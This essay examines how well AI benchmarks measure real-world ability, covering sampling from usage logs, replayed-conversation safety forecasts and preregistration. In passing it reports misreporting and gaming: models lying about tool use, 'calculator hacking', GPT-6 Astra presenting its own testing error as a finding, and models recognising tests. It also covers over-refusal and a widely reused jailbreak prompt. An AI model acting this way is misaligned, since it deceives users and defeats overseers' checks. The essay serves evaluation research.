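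Another problem is that language model benchmarks often combine many tasks into one ranking, and the order of two models can depend on which other models are included. Suppose a benchmark ranks models by their average position across three tasks, and model A beats model B on two of them. A averages 1.33 and B averages 1.67, so A leads. Then two weak models enter the ranking. They come last on the tasks A won but finish between B and A on the third. A's average becomes 2 and B's stays at 1.67, so B leads, although neither model's answers changed. Averaging scores instead of positions avoids this, but the result then depends on how much each task counts.

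### One ability behind many benchmarks

Nobody has run an experiment like ImageNot on the leading language models, but many of them have been tested on the same benchmarks. Epoch AI combines such results into a single number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index, using the formula of Ho and colleagues. It also compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the models tested on both. The median rank correlation was 0.73 across all pairs, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

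Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from November 2025, uses principal component analysis to look for the abilities behind these correlations. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most between models, then the one that varies most after removing the first, and so on. If 20 benchmarks were unrelated, each component would account for roughly 5% of the variance. In Epoch AI's data, the first component accounted for about half of it. All its main weights were positive, so models that did well on science questions also tended to do well at programming and mathematics.

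The second component was much smaller and borderline significant. It gave positive weights to tests of agents that operate a computer or do office tasks, and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models, which is why it was called "Claudiness". The other components looked like noise.

Epoch AI had to fill in missing scores with those of similar models, which may have made the benchmarks look more alike than they are. The number of factors also varies between studies. The *ADELE technical blog* cites two 2023 studies, one that found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and one that found only a single factor.

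A dominant factor doesn't have to be a single ability. Children's height and vocabulary are correlated because both increase with age, but teaching a child new words doesn't make the child taller. Similarly, language models may have many unrelated abilities that improve together because developers work on all of them. Epoch AI calls this explanation "contingent" and the alternative, a single underlying ability, "deep".

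The two explanations predict the same correlations between existing benchmarks but different results on unfamiliar prompts. If the deep explanation is right, a high index predicts success even on tasks that no developer prepared for, whereas under the contingent explanation it predicts success mainly on tasks like those that developers trained for. Epoch AI sees the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics. A new benchmark of an unusual skill would be a better test, but outsiders can't tell which skills are unusual for a model without knowing its training data.

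High correlations also depend on comparing models of very different ages. Almost any benchmark will rank a model from 2025 above one from 2019. Suppose each benchmark score is the sum of a common ability and a part peculiar to that benchmark, which has a standard deviation of 1. If ability has a standard deviation of 3 across the models, the correlation between two benchmarks is

3² / (3² + 1²) = 0.9.

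Among leading models whose abilities have a standard deviation of only 0.5, it is 0.2. Benchmarks can therefore be almost perfectly consistent in ranking new models above old ones and still be poor guides to which new model is best.

Most buyers face that second question. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166 points to Claude Fable 5.1's 164. But Lee calculated a separate index for each subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and Fable 5.1 led in software engineering by 167 to 164.

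### Benchmarks that share a name

For *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks themselves, so their results had no such gaps. Seventeen of the benchmarks covered capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 covered safety topics such as bias and the refusal of harmful requests. The researchers dropped eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or had formatting problems, and compared the models' rankings on the other 48.

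The capability benchmarks ranked models similarly, except for summarization. Rankings on reasoning benchmarks matched those on knowledge benchmarks about as closely as they matched those on other reasoning benchmarks. This supports the reply to the objection, because a model's rank on one capability benchmark is a good predictor of its rank on another. It also means that a high score on a "reasoning" benchmark isn't evidence of a separate ability to reason.

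Safety results carried over much less well. Two benchmarks meant to measure the same property, whether bias or refusal, often ranked the models in unrelated or even opposite orders.

Desai and colleagues also tested the item response model directly. For each pair of benchmarks, they hid 20% of the models' marks and predicted them in two ways, with one ability per model for both benchmarks or with a separate ability for each. They measured accuracy as the chance that a correct answer gets a higher predicted probability of being correct than a wrong one. For pairs with the same label, separate abilities raised this chance by only 0.012 on average for capability benchmarks and by 0.032 for safety benchmarks.

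The largest improvement, 0.062, was between benchmarks of refusal and of over-refusal (declining harmless requests). Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so a good result on one kind of benchmark predicts a bad result on the other, a relationship that a single "safety" ability can't represent.

Agreement also depended on the answer format and grading method. In one analysis, benchmarks that shared both agreed more than benchmarks that shared a label, and those graded by a language model formed a separate group. Part of what carries over between benchmarks may therefore be skill at a format.

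The bias benchmark BBQ shows that a benchmark's label can be misleading about what it measures. Some of its questions tell a short story that doesn't say which of two people fits a stereotype, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. A model may get these questions wrong because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ is often the only bias benchmark that companies report for new commercial models.

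They don't conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made. Fair treatment in a hiring decision and fair treatment in a story may be different things, and if so, there is no reason to expect the rankings to agree.

### Why exams work for people

Many benchmark questions come from exams, and a few dozen questions are usually enough to judge a student. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the limited number of ways people misunderstand a concept. A student who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one question can expose the mistake. The paper calls a minimal set of questions a keystone if a person who answers all of them correctly must have understood the concept.

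Inferring from a few correct answers that a language model understands a concept works only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people. In an example from Mancoridis and colleagues, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it correctly said that the words didn't rhyme. The researchers named this pattern after Potemkin villages, fake settlements built to impress visitors.

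"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested whether seven models could use concepts they had defined correctly. The test covered 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and the models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, the models still failed 40% of the tasks in each of two categories, producing an example and editing one. They were wrong about 27% of the time when asked to recognize examples, which the paper reports as a failure rate of 0.55 on a scale where 1 means guessing.

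All seven models are now old. The researchers didn't give the same tasks to people, so the claim that a person who knew the definition would have passed relies on selected examples. Nearly all the models' definitions were correct, so this test could hardly show whether models that define concepts better also use them better.

The researchers did try a harder keystone, which also required correct answers to some questions about examples. It helped only modestly, but they counted a concept as understood only if the model also answered ten further questions correctly. That standard is strict, because a model that is right 90% of the time gets all ten right only 35% of the time.

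Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a score carries over to other questions from the same exam, but object to using it as evidence about other kinds of task. An assistant that can explain an airline's refund policy perfectly may still misapply it to a booking, so the airline should test the assistant on bookings.

### From benchmark scores to paid work

*Line Goes Up?* (Fodor, February 2025) argues more broadly that rising scores don't reliably indicate rising ability, because models learn the style of popular benchmarks and benchmark makers rarely check whether their scores predict anything useful. On one science benchmark, GPT-4 got 65% of the published physics questions right but only 26% of newly generated ones. Fodor concludes that language models lack robust competence in many language and reasoning tasks.

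Much of Fodor's evidence came from models that are now several generations old. Newer models have also improved on the Remote Labor Index, a test much closer to ordinary work. It gives AI agents real freelance projects, such as architecture and animation, and human evaluators decide whether a client would accept the results. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent completed 2.5% of projects to that standard when the test came out. Later results were 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5.

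Part of the increase may come from the better harness that the newer models used. Still, the increase is evidence against the idea that only benchmark scores have been rising. The results also support Fodor's warning about inferring ability from a high score, since a client would have rejected about five in six of Fable 5's projects.

The gap may exist partly because benchmark makers prefer tasks a machine can grade. METR (2025), a research organization that tests AI agents, suggested this explanation for a conflict in its own results. It had estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could handle software tasks that take people about an hour, but AI tools slowed developers down in a controlled trial that included many tasks of that length.

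*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a test of six models on tasks based on the work of Epoch AI's own staff, such as planning research and designing graphics. Epoch AI judged the results by the standards it applies to employees, without machine grading. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led in October 2026, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average, but staff would still have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

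Epoch AI removed a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. The average score therefore understates how much of the organization's work a model can do, just as benchmark makers lower scores when they keep only questions that models fail.

In November, Epoch AI repeated the test with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the employee standard, including the two at the top of the Capabilities Index. Those two were almost tied on the index, but GPT-6.2 Astra met 65% of the requirements, 17 percentage points fewer than Claude Fable 5.2. Both models were strong, as their index scores suggested, but the scores didn't show a difference between them that mattered to this employer.

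The size of the difference is uncertain because the October round had only five categories of work. If the gap between two models had a standard deviation of 20 points across five categories, the average gap would have a standard error of about 9 points, and a 17-point gap would be just under two standard errors.

Another test of professional work ranked the same two models in the opposite order. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, finance and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. Both rankings can be right, because an employer who needs research plans and one who needs chip designs have different target populations. Neither test shows which model would answer an airline's customers better.

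## Drawing tests from a defined population

To find out which model would answer its customers better, the airline can test both on a random sample of the questions its customers send. Random sampling prevents selection bias but takes more preparation than downloading a benchmark.

### From a million questions to an interval

The airline first defines its target population, for example all the questions that customers sent its assistant last year. It also has to decide whether to draw questions or customers at random. Drawing questions gives more weight to customers who write often, while drawing customers gives each of them the same weight.

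Next, the airline needs a list that covers the population, which statisticians call a sampling frame. Here the frame is the assistant's log of a million questions. An airline without a log could sample questions as they arrive, for example by keeping each one with a probability of one in 1,000.

A lottery for 1,000 questions would now give a fair overall result. But only 2% of the questions are about refunds, where mistakes are expensive, so the sample would contain about 20 of them. If the assistant made costly mistakes on two of the 20, the 95% interval for its error rate on refunds would run from 3% to 30%. Stratified sampling solves this problem. The airline divides the log into groups, called strata, and draws a fixed number of questions at random from each:

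| | Refund questions | All other questions |
|---|---|---|
| In the log | 20,000 | 980,000 |
| Drawn for the test | 500 | 500 |
| Questions that each one represents | 40 | 1,960 |
| Costly mistakes in the test | 50 | 10 |
| Estimated costly mistakes in the log | 2,000 | 19,600 |

The assistant made 60 mistakes on 1,000 test questions, or 6%, but half of those questions were about refunds. Weighting each mistake by the number of questions it represents gives 21,600 in a million, or 2.2%. If W₁ and W₂ are the strata's shares of the log and s₁ and s₂ the standard errors within them, the standard error of the weighted rate is

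√(W₁²s₁² + W₂²s₂²).

This gives an interval of ±1.2 points for the overall error rate, slightly wider than the ±0.9 from a simple random sample, but the airline also learns that the error rate on refunds is 10% ± 2.6 points. If it wanted only the overall rate, the best design would include about 42 refund questions.

The airline can then report that this version of the assistant, with these instructions, would make a costly mistake on an estimated 1.0% to 3.4% of the questions customers sent last year.

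A cheap language model can sort the million questions into strata. If it puts some refund questions in the wrong stratum, the overall estimate is still unbiased, because every question keeps a known chance of selection.

Weighting can change a result considerably. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, had a language model label conversations by whether the user's task was completed, and two people checked a stratified sample of the labels. One agreed with the model on 52% of the sample and the other on 39%. After weighting for how common each label was, estimated agreement was 72% for the first person and 81% for the second, which reversed their order.

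Stratifying can also reduce the amount of human marking needed. *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (2026) estimated the average human score of 25,996 essays from 7,798 human scores and ChatGPT's scores for all of them. Drawing the 7,798 at random within strata, instead of from all the essays at once, reduced the variance of the estimate by about a quarter. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) shows how to set the share of replies that people review in each stratum when a language model's marks predict human marks better in some strata than in others.

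### Who is missing from public logs

Researchers without a log of their own often use public ones. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a million conversations that visitors to Chatbot Arena and a related demo site had with 25 models between April and August 2023. Most of the visitors were hobbyists and researchers. In a sample of 100,000 conversations, most questions were about coding and software, and some groups of near-identical messages probably came from scripts.

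Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected another log, *WildChat*, by offering free access to ChatGPT on Hugging Face, a website popular with AI developers. In exchange, users agreed to let the researchers publish their conversations, which gave people who wanted privacy good reason to stay away. The log contains about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Users didn't need an account, and the researchers suspect that this anonymity attracted toxic messages. Automated filters flagged more than 10% of users' messages, mostly for sexual content.

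Hicke and Tomlinson compared WildChat with random samples of conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from 2024. WildChat's users resembled Copilot's heaviest users more than its occasional ones. Among people active on ten days or fewer, creative writing made up 21.6% of conversations in WildChat and 3.5% in Copilot, while travel made up 0.6% in WildChat and 3.2% in Copilot. A benchmark drawn at random from WildChat would therefore be a poor guide to how well a model answers ordinary people's travel questions, however many items it had.

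A newer log, *ShareChat* (2025), consists of conversations that users had shared through public links. These users didn't know researchers would collect their conversations, so they had no reason to write differently for a study. But people tend to share conversations they find valuable or presentable, and fewer than 1% of the conversations in the log were with Claude.

### Replaying real conversations with a new model

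Companies that run chatbots have much better sampling frames. In December 2025, OpenAI described a method it called production evaluations, which uses real conversations to test a model before release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, present its successor from June 2026:

1. Draw users' messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, after removing identifying details.
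2. Cut off each conversation after the chosen message.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Have a language model check the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of bad replies is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same check on real conversations with the new model and compare.

The team analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts ranged from excellent to very poor:

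| Misbehaviour (per 100,000 replies) | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking means using the web browser to do sums while pretending to search. Its actual rate was 21 times the forecast.

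The researchers compared replayed conversations with a standard safety test made up of prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. Over three releases, 13 rates of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replayed conversations correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and the standard test predicted seven. When smaller changes were included, replayed conversations were right on 20 of 27 and the standard test on 16.

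A simpler forecast, that every rate would stay the same, was harder to beat. On GPT-5.4, predictions from replayed conversations were no better than this forecast by the average score the team had chosen in advance. They were closer to the true rates in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine where it changed less. Replaying conversations therefore seems most useful when a new model behaves very differently from the old one.

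The largest errors came mainly from differences between the test software and the real service. Without those differences, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5, even though the prompts came from users of an older model. This supports using recent real prompts, but also shows that a good sample is not enough if the test software differs from the real service.

Replaying is harder for agents, whose next step depends on files and websites that may have changed. Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the responses of a coding agent's tools. When this model had access to the original run, a copy of the code and other aids, a second model mistook the imitation for the real run 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

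The log leaves out some users too. The sample contained only people who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. It excluded business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attachments and requests from other companies' software. If an airline built its customer assistant on OpenAI's models, for example, the sample would include none of that assistant's conversations with customers.

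### Who holds the logs

Privacy is a good reason not to publish these conversations, but withholding them means that only the company whose model is being tested can use the best sampling frame. Outsiders can't redraw the sample or check how the company filtered it.

In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried the method with WildChat instead. They replayed roughly 100,000 conversations with five OpenAI models and compared the results with rates from private logs. Nearly all the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate. Williams and colleagues tested three of the models and found that forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations.

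WildChat did much worse on misbehaviour connected with tools and long tasks, which hardly occur in it. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that companies check public datasets against their private logs and publish how well they match. Outsiders would then know roughly how far to trust a public log, though they would still have to take the company's word for the comparison.

### Questions written by a program

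Testers don't need logs if a program generates the questions. The airline's program could pick a bag's weight, a route and a ticket type with stated probabilities, put them into a question and calculate the correct fee. Testers then know the population exactly, and the program can produce questions that no model has seen in training. A similar program could replace the AIME's convenient numbers with numbers from a stated range.

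The score applies to the population of questions the program generates, which may not resemble the questions customers ask. If the program picks whole numbers from 1 to 40 kg with equal probability, a fifth of the bags will be over the 32 kg limit. If only 1% of customers' bags are that heavy, the test overrepresents them by a factor of 20. The airline could take the weights from its own records, but it would still have to imitate how customers write. The design effect also limits how much testers can learn from many questions with the same template.

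Questions written by a language model have no stated distribution, because nobody knows how likely the model is to produce a question on each topic. Bean and colleagues found that 47.5% of the benchmarks they reviewed used synthetic examples to increase their size, and warned that such examples may not be representative.

### Data that developers cannot see

Once testers publish their questions, developers can train on them. In July 2026, NIST launched AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a programme that keeps the data hidden. According to its road map (NIST, 2026), data providers submit an unpublished dataset and a task, and developers submit models. NIST runs the models itself and publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty. AITE started with three tests and results from one model. The first tests involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to NIST's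 *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*. NIST hopes to expand the programme to hundreds of tasks.

Hiding the data makes it much harder to train on the test or drop inconvenient items, but it doesn't make the tasks a random sample. Organizations volunteer their datasets, and in the early phases NIST will choose among them partly by ease of adding them and potential impact. NIST's *FAQs* warn readers not to expect similar performance on new data and tasks, though some generalization might become possible once there are many more datasets. For now, an AITE score is good evidence about one dataset. A hospital that contributes data could learn a lot from the score if it sampled the data properly from its own cases.

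### When use changes

Even a perfect sample of last year's questions may not represent what people ask this year. Hicke and Tomlinson found that between April and September 2024, simple factual questions fell from 62% to 49% of Bing Copilot conversations, while requests to write text rose from 6% to 12%. Individual users hardly changed their habits, and most of the shift came from new users who wanted different things. A company that kept testing on its early users' prompts would have missed it.

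Strata help if their shares of the total change but the questions within each stratum stay about as hard. For example, if storms raised refund questions from 2% to 10% of the total, the airline could reweight its existing results, without running new tests, and expect an error rate of 2.8% instead of 2.2%.

Reweighting can't correct for questions that are absent from the log. If the airline lets its assistant change bookings for the first time, customers will ask it to do so, and last year's log will contain few or no such requests. Williams and colleagues caution that their results don't show that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do. When it released GPT-5.4, OpenAI also warned that its estimates reflected a particular point in time.

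Attackers pose a different problem because they look for prompts that work and then repeat them. In WildChat, 211 users sent a total of 3,903 copies of one prompt designed to get around the model's safety training, and the filters flagged 62% of the replies. Zhao and colleagues found that many such prompts were identical to ones circulating online. A random sample drawn before someone posted the prompt would have given it almost no weight. Testers therefore still need red teams and safety benchmarks, even though Kaur showed that the benchmarks' prompts look little like ordinary queries.

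A random sample can also miss very rare failures. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and giving them less weight afterwards, as the airline did with refunds. This works only if testers can tell in advance which conversations are risky.

### When a model can tell that it is a test

Results on test questions carry over to real use only if the model treats the two alike. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified at least 98.9% of ordinary test runs as tests, often because they contained exam-style questions or requests for a file called solution.py. It classified only about 5% of real conversations as tests, and about 5% of the tests that replayed real conversations. A model that behaved well only when it thought it was in a test would therefore be much easier to catch with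 replayed conversations than with a benchmark.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found that 12 models had a weaker but still clear ability to tell tests from real use. Given one record of each, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In each of the three commercial model families, the newest model did this best.

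A model that can recognize a test when asked may not think about it during the test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a study that looked for signs of recognition inside a model without asking it. The study found them on about 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems and in under 1% of real conversations with Claude. Recognition also doesn't always change behaviour. For example, a model that notices it is taking a mathematics exam may solve the problems as it otherwise would. The concern is greatest for tests of honesty and safety, where a model might have learned that good behaviour matters more when someone is checking.

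Replayed conversations still contain some clues that they are tests. Li and colleagues found that which model wrote the earlier replies accounted for about 11% of the variation in how test-like a real conversation seemed. Conversations with Claude models generally looked more real than those with GPT or Gemini models, whichever model was judging. Having the model under test rewrite up to nine of the last messages did not remove the difference. The researchers recommend using conversations from the same family as the model under test, which a company can do with its own logs but outsiders often can't.

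### Registering a test in advance

Even with random draws, a tester can draw five samples and publish only the best result. Preregistration makes this harder. Before running the test, the tester publishes a dated plan that names the population, the items or the rule for drawing them, the model version, the harness, the scoring and the analysis. Anyone can then compare the published result with the plan and see whether the tester dropped items, changed the scoring, or tested many variants and reported only the best.

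*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) locked its prompts, pass criteria and judging scripts before collecting any data. Its software stopped if a provider returned a model version other than the registered one. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) fixed its claims in writing and then scored its test data exactly once. One effect that had been 0.22 in the development data was −0.01 in the test data, and the paper reported that the claim had failed. Without the registration, the researchers could have left out the failed claim without readers knowing.

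Researchers can still depart from a registered plan, but registration lets readers see how. *IatroBench* (2026), which tests whether models withhold medical information, planned to exclude empty replies but instead gave GPT-5.2's empty replies a harm score of 4. The paper lists this change and reports that under the original plan, five of the six models would have met the criterion for the first hypothesis, and GPT-5.2 would not have.

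Williams and colleagues first registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. After the release they made their simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the actual rates. They then found two errors in the registered figures, both of which had favoured their own method. One had made the standard safety test look less accurate than it was, and the other had put the previous model's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7.

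If replayed conversations were no more accurate than the standard test, the chance of an advantage as large as the one observed would be 0.6% with the April forecasts and 4.7% after the corrections. The team doesn't treat the corrected result as confirmation, because it made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

A dated plan also can't prove that the tester hadn't already run the test in private. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) avoids this problem by registering an analysis and then running it on the first suitable model released afterwards. It registered its plan on March 25, 2026, and the first suitable model was Grok 4.20. This works for outsiders, but a developer can run the test on its own model before releasing it.

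Registration also doesn't improve a badly chosen set of questions. If the airline had registered its reversed test, with 70% hard questions, an assistant that gets 81.5% of customers' questions right would still have had an expected score of 63.5%.
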